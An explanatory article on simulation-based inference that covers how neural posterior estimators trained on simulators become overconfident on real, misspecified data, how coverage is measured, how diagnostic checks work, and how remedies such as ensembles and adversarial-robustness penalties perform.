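# Does widening predictive uncertainty protect simulation-trained models from overconfidence on real data?

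## Training on a simulator and predicting the real world

Many predictive models learn from artificial data. A program called a simulator generates examples with their correct answers, a neural network trains on them, and its users then apply it to real observations, which the simulator imitates imperfectly. Scientists use this method to estimate quantities they cannot easily measure, and engineers in robotics and computer vision use it to avoid collecting and labelling real data. Such a model usually attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It learns this uncertainty from simulated data too, and on real data the uncertainty is often too small.

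*Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* (Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using a wind tunnel. The tunnel is a chamber with two fans that push air through it, barometers that measure the pressure at different places, and a hatch that opens an additional hole to the outside. An experimenter gives the intake fan a short burst of power and records how the pressure inside changes. The task is to infer the hatch position, a number between 0 and 45, from the pressure curve alone. The simulator is a simplified physical model of the tunnel that produces a pressure curve for a given hatch position.

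In this tunnel the experimenters set the hatch themselves, so they know its true setting for every real curve. In other applications the true value is harder to obtain. Wehenkel and colleagues mention the state of a patient's heart and arteries, which doctors would like to infer from non-invasive signals, and industrial processes in which measuring the quantity of interest requires a slow laboratory analysis. A simulator can supply labelled examples using only computing time. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) report in *Simulation-Based Inference*, a practical guide to the field, that most successful applications have needed at least a few thousand simulations, which a fast program can produce in an afternoon.

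### Learning a posterior from simulated pairs

Let $\theta$ stand for the quantity to be predicted (the hatch position), $x$ for a simulated observation and $y$ for a real one. A simulator takes $\theta$ and some random numbers and returns $x$. Running it many times at the same $\theta$ gives different outputs, and their distribution, $p(x\mid\theta)$, is the likelihood. The prior, $p(\theta)$, describes which values of $\theta$ are plausible before anyone looks at an observation. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over $\theta$ after seeing an observation:

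$$p(\theta\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(x)}.$$

For most simulators, the likelihood can't be computed. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) illustrates this with a simulation of a falling feather. At each small time step, the feather and the air around it move randomly, which changes the drag. The probability of a given fall time $x$ is therefore an integral over every possible history of these movements, $p(x\mid\theta)=\int p(x\mid z,\theta)\,p(z\mid\theta)\,dz$, where $\theta$ is the simulator's parameters and $z$ collects all the random steps. This integral can't be computed, but running the program once draws a sample from $p(x\mid\theta)$. Simulation-based inference (SBI) methods estimate $\theta$ from such samples alone.

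Its most direct member is neural posterior estimation (NPE). The user draws many values $\theta_i$ from the prior, runs the simulator on each to get $x_i$, and trains a network $q_\phi(\theta\mid x)$, with adjustable weights $\phi$, that takes an observation and outputs a whole distribution over $\theta$. Ideally this distribution would match the posterior, so a natural goal is to make the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another) as small as possible:

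$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid x)}\left[\log p(\theta\mid x)-\log q_\phi(\theta\mid x)\right].$$

The unknown posterior appears in the first logarithm, but that term does not depend on $\phi$, so it drops out of the optimisation. What remains is an average over simulated pairs:

$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}\left[\log q_\phi(\theta\mid x)\right]\ \approx\ \max_\phi\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_\phi(\theta_i\mid x_i).$$

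Training rewards the network for putting high probability on the value of $\theta$ that produced each simulation. With unlimited simulations, a flexible enough network and perfect optimisation, $q_\phi$ equals the simulator's posterior.

In the simplest version of NPE, the network outputs a normal distribution with mean $m(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$, which is its stated uncertainty. Training maximises, up to a constant, the average of $-\log s(x)-(\theta-m(x))^2/2s(x)^2$. A smaller $s(x)$ raises the first term but increases the penalty for errors in the second, and the average is highest when $s(x)^2$ equals the average squared error among simulations that look like $x$. So $s(x)$ estimates how wrong the network tends to be on simulated data. Errors on real data do not affect it, because training uses no real observations.

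### Coverage, and why it is not enough

Users usually want an interval, or a region when there are several parameters, that contains the truth with a stated probability, rather than the whole distribution. A credible region at nominal level $1-\alpha$ is a set of values with total posterior probability $1-\alpha$. Many sets meet this definition, and the usual choice is the one built by adding values in order of decreasing posterior density.

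Coverage is the share of cases in which the predicted region contains the true value. A predictor is calibrated if its coverage equals the nominal level at every level, overconfident if its coverage is below the nominal level, and conservative if its coverage is at or above it. A network whose 90% intervals contain the true hatch position in 60 of 100 trials is overconfident at that level. Delaunoy argues that overconfidence is the worse fault in science because it can lead researchers to reject a correct theory, while excessive uncertainty can only keep them from rejecting a wrong one.

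Frequentist coverage is stricter than the coverage SBI papers normally measure, because a confidence region must reach its nominal level for every fixed $\theta$, not only on average over different values of $\theta$. The exact posterior is guaranteed to be calibrated on average if $\theta$ is drawn from the prior and $x$ from the simulator, and the guarantee needs both conditions. When they hold, a fraction $1-\alpha$ of all cases with the same $x$ have their $\theta$ inside the region, because the region is defined to contain $1-\alpha$ of the posterior probability.

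To see all levels at once, one plots coverage against nominal level. Calibration puts this coverage curve on the diagonal, and an overconfident predictor has a curve below it. Wehenkel and colleagues reduce the curve to one number, the signed area between the diagonal and the curve:

$$A=\int_0^1\left[(1-\alpha)-\text{coverage}(1-\alpha)\right]d\alpha.$$

Positive values indicate overconfidence and negative values underconfidence. The area reaches $+0.5$ when every interval at every level misses the true value, and $-0.5$ when even the narrowest intervals always contain it. It is a crude measure because opposite errors can cancel. The area can be zero when the curve runs below the diagonal at some levels and above it at others, or when the predictor is overconfident on half of its observations and too cautious on the rest. When there are several parameters, Wehenkel and colleagues compute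 the area for each one separately and average the results, so this doesn't detect errors in how the parameters depend on each other.

Calibration has a larger gap, which is that a predictor can be calibrated without using the data. If hatch positions are spread evenly between 0 and 45, a predictor that ignores the pressure curve and always returns the prior gives a central 90% interval from 2.25 to 42.75 for every curve, and exactly 90% of true positions lie inside it. The same holds at every other level, so the coverage curve lies on the diagonal and the signed area is zero, even though the predictor has learned nothing about the hatch from the pressure curve. Deistler and colleagues warn that the prior passes the standard coverage checks. A posterior that uses only the height of the pressure peak also passes them, and is just as calibrated as the posterior that uses the whole curve.

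A second measure is needed to reward informative predictions. The usual one is the average log density that the predictor assigns to the true values in a labelled test set. This is the NPE training objective computed on test cases. With an infinite test set, only the true posterior maximises it. In the hatch example the prior scores $-\log 45\approx-3.8$, while a calibrated normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit scores about $-1.4$. Wehenkel and colleagues use the prior's score as a floor for any calibrated method, assuming the prior is correct, and the score of a network they train and test on simulations as a ceiling.

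RoPE, a method proposed by Wehenkel and colleagues, corrects a simulator's posterior with a small labelled real sample and includes a setting that pulls the result towards the prior. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) tested RoPE on a Gaussian problem and found that it came closer to calibration than competing methods when labelled real data were scarce, but did not improve significantly with more data. The paper tentatively attributes this to RoPE's settings, which bias it towards the prior, and the paper's own method still outperformed RoPE overall on the same problem. Good coverage from very little data may therefore reflect being pulled towards the prior as much as successful correction.

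### When a simulator counts as misspecified

The exact posterior is no longer automatically calibrated when real observations behave differently from simulated ones. Statisticians call this mismatch misspecification, but the literature uses the word in two senses, and a simulator can be misspecified in one sense but not the other.

In the older sense, a simulator is misspecified if no value of $\theta$ makes its output distribution equal to the distribution of the real observations. Wehenkel and colleagues attribute this formulation to a 2022 paper by Cannon, Ward and Schmon. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which uses examples from particle physics, similarly refers to a family of models that does not cover the process behind the data. Deistler and colleagues apply the idea to single observations and include the prior. Their simulator of a thrown ball is misspecified for a throw that a strong gust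 carries further than any simulated throw, and also for a backward throw, because their prior allows only positive angles.

Wehenkel and colleagues propose a definition aimed at prediction. They assume that $\theta$ has a physical meaning outside the simulator, so that real pairs $(\theta,y)$ exist and follow some unknown distribution $p^*(\theta,y)$. This distribution implies a true posterior, $p^*(\theta\mid y)$, the best possible prediction of the real $\theta$ from the real observation. The simulator is misspecified if, for some set of pairs, the prior is right and yet

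$$p^*(\theta\mid y)\neq p(\theta\mid x=y).$$

This definition requires the prior to be correct, so any misspecification comes from the simulator. It concerns whether the posterior transfers to the real world, which is the sense of "misspecification" that matters for coverage.

A small example in the appendix of Wehenkel and colleagues separates the two. A noisy sensor takes $n$ independent readings $y_1,\dots,y_n$ of a quantity whose true value is $\theta^*$. Each reading comes from a normal distribution with mean $\theta^*$ and variance 1. The simulator's designer wrongly believes the sensor adds a constant offset $\lambda>0$, so the simulator draws readings from a normal distribution with mean $\theta+\lambda$ and variance 1.

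By the data-fit definition nothing is amiss. Set $\theta=\theta^*-\lambda$ and the simulator reproduces the real readings exactly, noise and all. Now take a prior that is normal with variance 1 and centred on the truth, which is as favourable to the simulator as a prior can be. Multiplying prior and likelihood and completing the square gives a normal posterior with

$$\text{mean}=\frac{\theta^*-n\lambda+\sum_i y_i}{n+1},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

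Since the readings average $\theta^*$, the posterior mean sits on average $\lambda n/(n+1)$ below the true value. More readings make this offset larger, up to the full $\lambda$, while the posterior keeps narrowing. With $\lambda=1$, the formulas give the following coverage for the 95% interval over repeated sets of readings:

| Readings $n$ | Average offset of the posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Coverage of the 95% interval |
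|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 23% |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.2% |

With one reading, the well-placed prior still keeps the posterior near the truth, but with 24 readings the interval is short, stable from one experiment to the next, and almost always excludes the true value. An independent measurement of $\theta^*$ would expose the error, but examining this sensor's readings more closely would not, because the simulator can match them perfectly.

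The feather example shows the same problem less cleanly. Before adding drag to his simulator, Delaunoy fits a model with gravity alone to three illustrative fall times of 4.68, 6.97 and 9.69 seconds, from heights of 3, 5 and 7 metres. The posterior for gravitational acceleration lies roughly between 0.14 and 0.25 metres per second squared, while the real value is about 9.8. The model compensates for the missing air resistance by making gravity about fifty times too weak. A test of whether the remaining errors look like measurement noise still gives a p-value of 0.47, which is no reason to reject the model. More fall times would probably reveal the misfit.

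A simulator can also fail the data-fit definition even though its exact posterior is correct. Suppose that each pressure curve from the tunnel came with a reading of the room's humidity, unrelated to the hatch and to the pressure, and that the simulator drew its humidity values from the wrong distribution. No hatch position would then reproduce the real data, but the exact posterior for the hatch would still be correct. Similar reasoning justifies an old habit that Deistler and colleagues describe, in which scientists reduce their observations to a few hand-picked summaries that they expect the simulator to get right and discard the features that it cannot reproduce.

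### Approximation error and misspecification

The network also introduces an approximation error, which is the difference between its output $q_\phi(\theta\mid x)$ and the simulator's exact posterior. This error arises because training uses a finite number of simulations, the network may not be flexible enough to represent the posterior, and the optimisation may stop at a poor solution. It exists even when the simulator matches reality perfectly.

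Delaunoy shows that NPE can be wrong even on simulated data, using the feather simulator, now with drag. He trained NPE on 10,000 simulated pairs and tested it on new simulations. Each test draws a true $\theta$ from the prior, simulates an observation, draws a set of values from the network's posterior for that observation, and counts how many fall below the true $\theta$. If the posterior were exact, this count, called the rank, would be equally likely to take any possible value. NPE's ranks departed from that pattern (p = 0.000033), although plots of individual posteriors had looked reasonable. Misspecification cannot have contributed, because the training and test data came from the same program. The test shows that an error exists, but not how large it is or whether it makes the network overconfident.

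These tests are easy to run because the simulator supplies the true values, and poor results have obvious remedies, such as more simulations or a better network. But the tests cannot detect misspecification. Deistler and colleagues call the simulated test pairs a "calibration set", while Wehenkel and colleagues reserve that name for real observations with known true values. The shared name obscures the fact that the two sets can detect different problems. A model can have a perfect coverage curve on simulated pairs and only 0.2% coverage on the real sensor. Wehenkel and colleagues point out that the gap between simulator and reality becomes observable only when real data are available. Better training does not close this gap, because in the sensor example even perfect training produces exactly the biased posterior.

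On observations unlike any simulation, the simulator's error and the network's error are hard to separate. The training objective is an average over simulated $x$, so it does not constrain the network's output elsewhere. Neural methods can behave erratically there and return a posterior unrelated to the true value. For the ball that flew too far, the network is not guaranteed to return either result that Deistler and colleagues note one might expect, the posterior of the longest simulated throw or a very wide posterior. The problem arises because the simulator never produced such a throw, but the posterior the user sees depends on how the network extrapolates.

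Where the simulator's posterior does exist, the total error on real data splits into two parts. Averaging over real pairs $(\theta,y)$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p^*(\theta\mid y)}{q_\phi(\theta\mid y)}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p^*(\theta\mid y)}{p(\theta\mid x=y)}\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\theta\mid x=y)}{q_\phi(\theta\mid y)}\right].$$

The left side is how much worse the network's log score is than the true posterior's. The first term on the right is the loss from misspecification, which is never negative. The second is the loss from approximation error, which is never negative on simulated data but can be negative on real data, because the average is then taken over cases for which the simulator's posterior is wrong. A network that spreads its probability more widely than the simulator's exact posterior, whether through poor training or by design, can therefore predict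 the real world better than a network that reproduces that posterior.

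## How simulation-trained models behave on real observations

Deistler and colleagues reject the expectation that inference would return "a very uncertain posterior" for observations unlike the network's training data. Such a posterior would correct part of the overconfidence by spreading probability more widely where the simulator is least reliable. The reasons for rejecting this expectation lie partly in Bayes' theorem and partly in how the network learns.

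### Why unfamiliar observations do not widen the posterior

*Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) uses a toy problem in which the prior for $\theta$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The simulator draws 100 readings from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and outputs their mean and standard deviation. The test observations, which stand in for real data, come from the same process, but with extra noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each reading. The standard deviation of the readings is therefore about $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ in the test observations, but always close to 1 in the simulations.

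In this simulator the readings scatter equally for every $\theta$, so the second summary contains no information about $\theta$ and the exact posterior depends only on the mean reading. The posterior is very nearly a normal distribution centred on that mean, with standard deviation 0.1, however widely the observed readings scatter. Bayes' theorem compares values of $\theta$ on the assumption that the simulator is right, so the possibility that it is wrong cannot widen the posterior. If the simulator could never produce the observation, the theorem would divide zero by zero and the exact posterior would be undefined.

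The extra noise makes the mean reading miss the true $\theta$ by more than the posterior allows for. A short calculation gives the coverage of the exact posterior's 95% interval, along with the distance of the second summary from its usual simulated value:

| Extra noise $\sigma$ | Standard deviation of the readings | Distance from the simulated value, in simulated standard deviations | Coverage of the true $\theta$ |
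|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 6 | 83% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 17 | 62% |
| 3 | 3.16 | 30 | 46% |
| 4 | 4.12 | 44 | 37% |

A perfectly trained network would have the coverage in the last column. A real network adds its own errors, because its training loss is an average over simulations. Among 100,000 simulations, the second summary stays roughly between 0.7 and 1.3, and within that range the network learns not to use it. There are no training examples at 2.24. Two networks that differ only outside that range have the same loss, so training does not favour the one with the wider posterior.

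The output at 2.24 therefore depends on how the fitted function extrapolates. Suppose the network has not fully learned that the second summary is irrelevant, and its posterior mean rises by 0.1 for each unit of that summary. On a typical simulation this moves the posterior by about 0.007, which is less than a tenth of its standard deviation and hard to notice. At 2.24 the same slope moves it by 0.12, more than a full standard deviation. The stated width can drift in the same way, either shrinking or growing.

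NPE can be overconfident on real data even when the inference network isn't extrapolating. When observations are long curves or images, NPE usually combines an embedding network, which compresses the observation into a short code, with an inference network, which turns the code into a posterior. The two are trained together, and the code needs to keep only what predicts $\theta$ in the simulations. Suppose that for the wind tunnel it keeps only the height of the pressure peak and the rate at which the pressure falls. If a real curve has a ripple that no simulated curve has, the ripple is lost in compression, and the curve gets the same code as a smooth curve with the same peak and rate of fall. The inference network then returns the same narrow posterior for both.

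In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) trained a network to compress 100 readings into a code of two numbers and infer their two-dimensional mean. When they changed the variance of the readings, the codes looked the same as those from ordinary simulations, so the change could not be detected from them.

### How the common methods fared as the error grew

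Cannon and colleagues used their toy problem in the first benchmark of neural SBI under misspecification. They tested NPE, neural likelihood estimation (NLE) and neural ratio estimation (NRE). NLE learns the likelihood $p(x\mid\theta)$ and then samples the posterior with a conventional algorithm. NRE trains a classifier whose output gives the ratio of the likelihood to $p(x)$. Their baseline was approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), an older method that doesn't use a neural network. It ran 100,000 simulations and kept the parameters of the 1% closest to the observation.

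For each problem, the study drew 50 simulated observations and altered each one at five levels, from no change to a large one. It then compared each method's posterior with the simulator's exact posterior for the altered observation, which was computable because the study used simple simulators. Coverage here means the share of the exact posterior's probability that falls inside the network's region. A network that copied the exact posterior would score as calibrated at every level, although at $\sigma=2$ in the toy problem its 95% interval would contain the true $\theta$ only 62% of the time. The benchmark measures approximation error on unfamiliar data and excludes the additional harm from the simulator's own error.

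| Problem | Change to the observations | Neural methods as the change grows | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem with two summaries | Extra noise in every reading | Less conservative and less predictable; NRE does best | Conservative at every level |
| Volatility of a market over 100 time steps | Steps 50 to 65 multiplied by 5, 25, 125 or 625 | All degrade substantially | Not conservative, probably because of bias |
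| Benchmark with five parameters (SLCP) | Noise added to the four simulated points | Increasingly overconfident and variable | Slightly overconfident at the highest level only |

On the toy problem at $\sigma=2$, the NPE and NLE posteriors for the same observation did not overlap. Retraining from a different random starting point gave a similar loss of accuracy, but the error of any particular network was unpredictable. A fixed offset to correct the error would therefore have to be estimated separately for each trained network, rather than once for the simulator.

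More simulations helped somewhat. Cannon and colleagues mark NPE on the toy problem as unusable at three of the five levels with 1,000 training simulations, at one level with 10,000, and at none with 100,000, though its coverage still worsened as the noise grew. Changing the number of layers or the type of network made no qualitative difference. Removing the second summary helped, and every method performed better on the toy problem when given the raw readings. Cannon and colleagues suggest that the standard deviation, which is useless for inferring $\theta$ and wrong in the altered data, acts as noise in the network's input.

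They also tried two remedies. An ensemble averages the posteriors of several networks trained from different starting points, in the hope that their errors differ. Ensembling improved results in most settings, but the ensemble was not always more conservative than an average single member. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network towards weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, since such solutions often generalise better to new data. It clearly helped NPE on the toy problem but did somewhat more harm than good to NLE and NRE at high noise. On the market problem it improved only NLE, which remained unusable, and on SLCP it helped NRE and NLE but not NPE. No combination prevented failure in every setting.

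ABC performed better on two of the three problems, which fits the explanation above. It keeps the simulations nearest the observation, however far away they are, so it has no fitted function to extrapolate. However, it usually needs far more simulations for similar accuracy, and it too failed on the market problem.

### How far a small change can move the posterior

The changes in that benchmark were mostly large. Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, asked how small a change could be and still ruin the posterior. They took a trained NPE network and an observation $x$, and searched for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that moves the network's posterior furthest:

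$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(\theta\mid x)\,\|\,q_\phi(\theta\mid x+\delta)\big).$$

Researchers trained models on 100,000 simulations for each of six benchmark problems, then altered 10,000 new simulated observations with targeted attacks. For comparison, they also added random noise of the same size to each observation. Targeted changes that were barely visible in a plot moved the posterior drastically. On every problem except a simple linear one included for comparison, they moved it several orders of magnitude further than the random noise did. Under the stronger attacks, the posteriors became overconfident around wrong values of $\theta$.

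An approximation used in the paper makes the size of this gap less surprising. For small changes the divergence is roughly $\tfrac12\delta^T I_x\delta$, where the Fisher information matrix $I_x$ describes how sensitive the posterior is to each direction of change in $x$. If the network outputs a normal distribution with mean $m(x)$ and a fixed standard deviation $s$, this becomes

$$D_{KL}\approx\frac{(\nabla m(x)\cdot\delta)^2}{2s^2}.$$

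The effect of a change to the observation depends on how far the posterior's centre moves relative to its stated uncertainty, so a narrow posterior is more fragile than a wide one. A change in the worst direction has an effect of $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $I_x$. A change in a random direction has an average effect of $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(I_x)/d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the observation. The worst-case effect can therefore be up to $d$ times the average. One of the simulators in the study, a model of three nerve cells in a crab, produces three voltage traces of 800 values each, so even in this simplified calculation a targeted change could have up to 2,400 times the average effect of a random one.

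Gloeckler and colleagues also checked whether the attacks worked by creating observations that the simulator could not have produced. They found some sign of this in an epidemic model, where infections in the altered curve rose again after almost reaching zero. But the best attack differed greatly between networks trained for the same problem, which suggests that most attacks exploited the particular network. The simulator's true posterior should hardly change when the observation changes so little.

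The effects of real mismatches probably fall somewhere between those of the random and targeted tests, which is a very wide range. Real instruments don't produce changes chosen to be the worst possible, so the targeted results don't predict how often a network will fail in practice. But simulator errors aren't random noise either. A drifting baseline, for example, shifts all 800 values of a voltage trace in the same direction, and its effect depends on how sensitive the network is to that shift.

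As a defence, Gloeckler and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the trace of $I_x$. As the formula above shows, a network can reduce this penalty by responding less steeply to the data or by outputting a larger $s$. Networks trained with the penalty were more conservative, and often stayed so even under strong attacks. At moderate settings, the log score on unaltered data fell only slightly. However, the penalty made training about four times slower, and it changes the posterior even with unlimited simulations. Under attack on the 31-parameter crab simulator, the ordinary network was overconfident and the penalised one was underconfident. Using ensembles or adding noise to the training data barely helped, although ensembles had helped somewhat in Cannon and colleagues' experiments.

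### What later work confirmed and changed

Both studies altered simulated observations, so neither measures coverage on real ones. Later work has supported their diagnosis and made it more precise. Schmitt and colleagues compared NPE with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a conventional algorithm that samples the posterior using the likelihood, on a five-parameter model that predicts reaction times when people choose between two options. On uncontaminated simulated data, the two methods gave very similar posteriors. When the researchers replaced 10% of the reaction times with very fast guesses, very slow responses like those of a person whose mind has wandered, or a mixture of the two, the posteriors differed considerably. Both methods assumed the same wrong model, so the difference came from error that the network added.

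*Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) explains that when the model is misspecified, MCMC converges with growing data on the value of $\theta$ that brings the model closest to the true one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A scientist can interpret that value, whereas an extrapolating network's answer has no such interpretation. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) describes the network's extrapolation as aggravating an older problem, which is that Bayesian regions lose their coverage when the model is wrong.

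Schmitt and colleagues also found that the damage depends on what the code retains. With a code of two numbers, the fewest that suffice for estimating two means, errors in the variance of the readings did little harm to the estimated posterior means. With four numbers, the errors changed the codes and made the estimates worse. This agrees with Cannon and colleagues' result after removing the uninformative summary, and it qualifies their conclusion that the failure is systematic. A misleading feature that the network never receives cannot affect its posterior, which is then close to the simulator's exact posterior and has similar coverage, whether good or poor.

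Newer network designs are still prone to overconfidence. Rosso and Mayo (2025), in *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference*, survey methods based on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. They list overconfidence under misspecification as one of the main difficulties, particularly for networks trained once and reused on every new observation.

### Why calibration tests on simulations miss the failure

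Someone who trains such a network will normally test its coverage on new simulations. Let $R(x)$ be the region that the network returns for observation $x$. The coverage measured by such a test is

$$\int P(\theta\in R(x)\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx,$$

where both the probability and the weight $p(x)$ come from the simulator. Real data can break either one. The weight is tiny wherever simulations are rare, so the network's behaviour there has almost no influence on the result. In the toy problem, fewer than one simulated observation in ten million has a standard deviation above 1.41, the typical value at the mildest level of extra noise. A test with 10,000 simulations has less than one chance in a thousand of including even one such case. Cannon and colleagues make the same point in general terms: simulated test cases seldom fall where the network is inaccurate, and real observations easily can.

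Even when a real observation looks ordinary, the other factor can be wrong. A test on simulations takes the true $\theta$ from the simulator, so it assumes that the simulator relates $\theta$ to the data correctly, which is in doubt. The posterior for the sensor with the imaginary offset therefore passes every such test.

Running more test simulations reduces the random error in the measured coverage but fixes neither fault. Deistler and colleagues describe local tests, which check calibration for one specific observation and can reveal errors that average out in a global test. But these tests also rely on simulated pairs, and some train another network on those pairs, which must also extrapolate when the observation is far from every simulation. Schmitt and colleagues' network for the two means showed excellent calibration on data from its own simulator, but its errors grew once they changed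 the data-generating process.

### Looking for a mismatch without labels

Several checks use real observations, which are often plentiful even where their true values are unknown. The simplest is the prior predictive check, which compares the real observation with the range of the simulated ones. Deistler and colleagues recommend it because it requires no trained network. It can miss an observation whose features are each ordinary but unusual in combination. A more thorough version fits a density to the simulated observations and tests whether the real one is exceptionally improbable under it.

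In a posterior predictive check, the user draws values of $\theta$ from the network's posterior for the real observation, runs the simulator on them, and compares the results with that observation. This check catches many gross failures. In the attacks by Gloeckler and colleagues, the new simulations resembled neither the original observation nor the altered one, so a user who ran the check would notice the problem. A bad network and a bad simulator can both produce a mismatch, so a mismatch alone does not identify the cause. Schmitt and colleagues call the check an indirect measure of misspecification because it depends on the quality of the posterior.

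A pass is harder to interpret. The check does not test the posterior's width, and Deistler and colleagues note that a posterior collapsed onto the single best-fitting $\theta$ could pass perfectly. It can also pass because the simulator compensates for its own error. In the sensor example, the simulator adds an offset of 1 that the real sensor lacks. The posterior settles too low, the simulator adds its offset back, and the predicted readings end up on average only $1/(n+1)$ above the true value:

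| Readings $n$ | Average error of the predicted readings | Coverage of the 95% interval for $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 96% |
| 8 | 0.11 | 23% |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.2% |

As data accumulate, the predictions improve and the coverage collapses.

Schmitt and colleagues proposed a check that does not use the posterior at all. It compares the codes of real observations with the codes of simulated ones. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes the simulated codes towards a standard normal distribution, so that departures from it are easy to recognise. Afterwards the user computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between simulated codes $z$ and real codes $\mathring z$:

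$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[\kappa(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}[\kappa(\mathring z,\mathring z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(z,\mathring z)].$$

The kernel $\kappa$ is large when two codes are close together, and the primes mark a second, independent draw. The discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are equal. To set a threshold for suspicious values, the user repeats the calculation many times with fresh simulations in place of the real data and chooses a level that few of those repetitions exceed.

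The method was often sensitive in tests. Using a model of tumour growth, Schmitt and colleagues simulated the death of 75% of the cells, which the training model did not include, and the test detected the difference essentially every time. For a model of COVID-19 case numbers, five real data sets were enough for reliable detection. The test generally has low power with very few data sets, and a single observation has to be quite extreme to be detected. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses the same discrepancy and adapts the summaries only when it indicates a mismatch.

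The test can detect only differences that the code preserves. When the code held two numbers per data set, the test detected a wrong prior but missed both a wrong variance and contaminated readings. The two numbers amount to the mean reading in each coordinate, whose variance across simulated data sets is 1.01, almost all of it from the prior. If real readings had four times the assumed variance, this figure would rise to 1.04, a difference that only a very large sample could reveal. Yet the 95% interval for each coordinate would cover the true value only about 67% of the time. A code of four numbers made the error detectable but also made the estimates worse, as described above. Schmitt and colleagues suggest choosing the code size according to whether the user cares more about detection or robustness.

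Disagreement within an ensemble is another warning sign. *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025) is based on the observation that networks trained on the same task should return similar posteriors wherever training has converged reliably. Where they extrapolate, their answers tend to diverge, as the unpredictable errors in the benchmark by Cannon and colleagues would suggest. If the simulator's exact posterior is itself wrong, well-trained networks will agree on the wrong answer, so checking for disagreement would not reveal the problem in the sensor example.

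All these checks examine only observations, but coverage depends on how observations relate to $\theta$. Suppose a laboratory uses the sensor on many objects and finds that the readings average 1 below what the simulator predicts. With enough objects, the distance test would detect this difference. The sensor may lack the offset that the simulator adds, in which case the posteriors are biased. Or the offset may be real and the objects may have lower values than the prior assumed, in which case posteriors based on many readings are nearly correct. Both explanations predict the same readings, so no statistic computed from the readings can distinguish them. The test can also raise a false alarm, as it would if the wind-tunnel code included the irrelevant humidity reading from the earlier example. To tell these cases apart, the laboratory needs the true values for at least some of its real objects.

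## Methods that make a predictor less confident

A network can be overconfident even when the simulator is perfect. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested seven inference methods on seven problems, from a simple queue to the masses of two merging black holes, with training budgets from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. The methods were NPE, NRE, sequential versions of NPE, NRE and NLE, and two forms of ABC. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, even though all the test observations came from the simulator itself. Small budgets tended to make the overconfidence worse, but a large budget did not always remove it.

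The sequential methods did particularly badly when given few simulations, although they are designed to need fewer. They concentrate on a single observation and work in rounds, each drawing the parameters for its new simulations from the previous round's posterior. If an early posterior wrongly excludes some value of $\theta$, later rounds hardly ever simulate that value, and Hermans and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence then grows from round to round. Checking these methods also takes a lot of computation, because a coverage test has to repeat the whole procedure for every test observation. With only 300 observations per setting, testing one sequential method took around 2,800 days of processor time, compared with about 200 for a method that trains one network for all observations.

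Measures of accuracy can fail to reveal overconfidence. Hermans and colleagues illustrate this with two approximations of the same posterior, one too narrow and one too wide. A classifier trained to tell samples of the approximation from samples of the exact posterior does equally well in both cases, so the two are equally good by that measure. Because they regard excessive width as the safer error, Hermans and colleagues call for algorithms that stay conservative even when they are inaccurate.

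One simple remedy leaves the network unchanged and relabels its credible regions. If the network's 98% regions contain the true value in 95% of test simulations, the user reports them as 95% regions. This corrects the regions' average coverage but does not correct the posterior, which other methods change directly.

### Averaging several networks

The ensembles that Hermans and colleagues tested averaged the posteriors of five networks trained on the same simulations:

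$$\bar q(\theta\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}q_j(\theta\mid x).$$

If network $j$ returns a distribution with mean $m_j$ and variance $s_j^2$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac1M\sum_j s_j^2+\frac1M\sum_j(m_j-\bar m)^2,$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of the means. The first term is the variance that the networks state themselves, and the second is their disagreement, which no single network can report.

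Suppose that the exact posterior is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that each network predicts a normal distribution with the correct width but a centre that is off by an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. A single network's 95% interval then contains the true value about 83% of the time. Averaging the distributions from five such networks reduces the error in the centre and widens the distribution, which raises coverage to about 98%. If all five networks make the same error, however, their predictions are identical, so averaging changes nothing and coverage stays at 83%.

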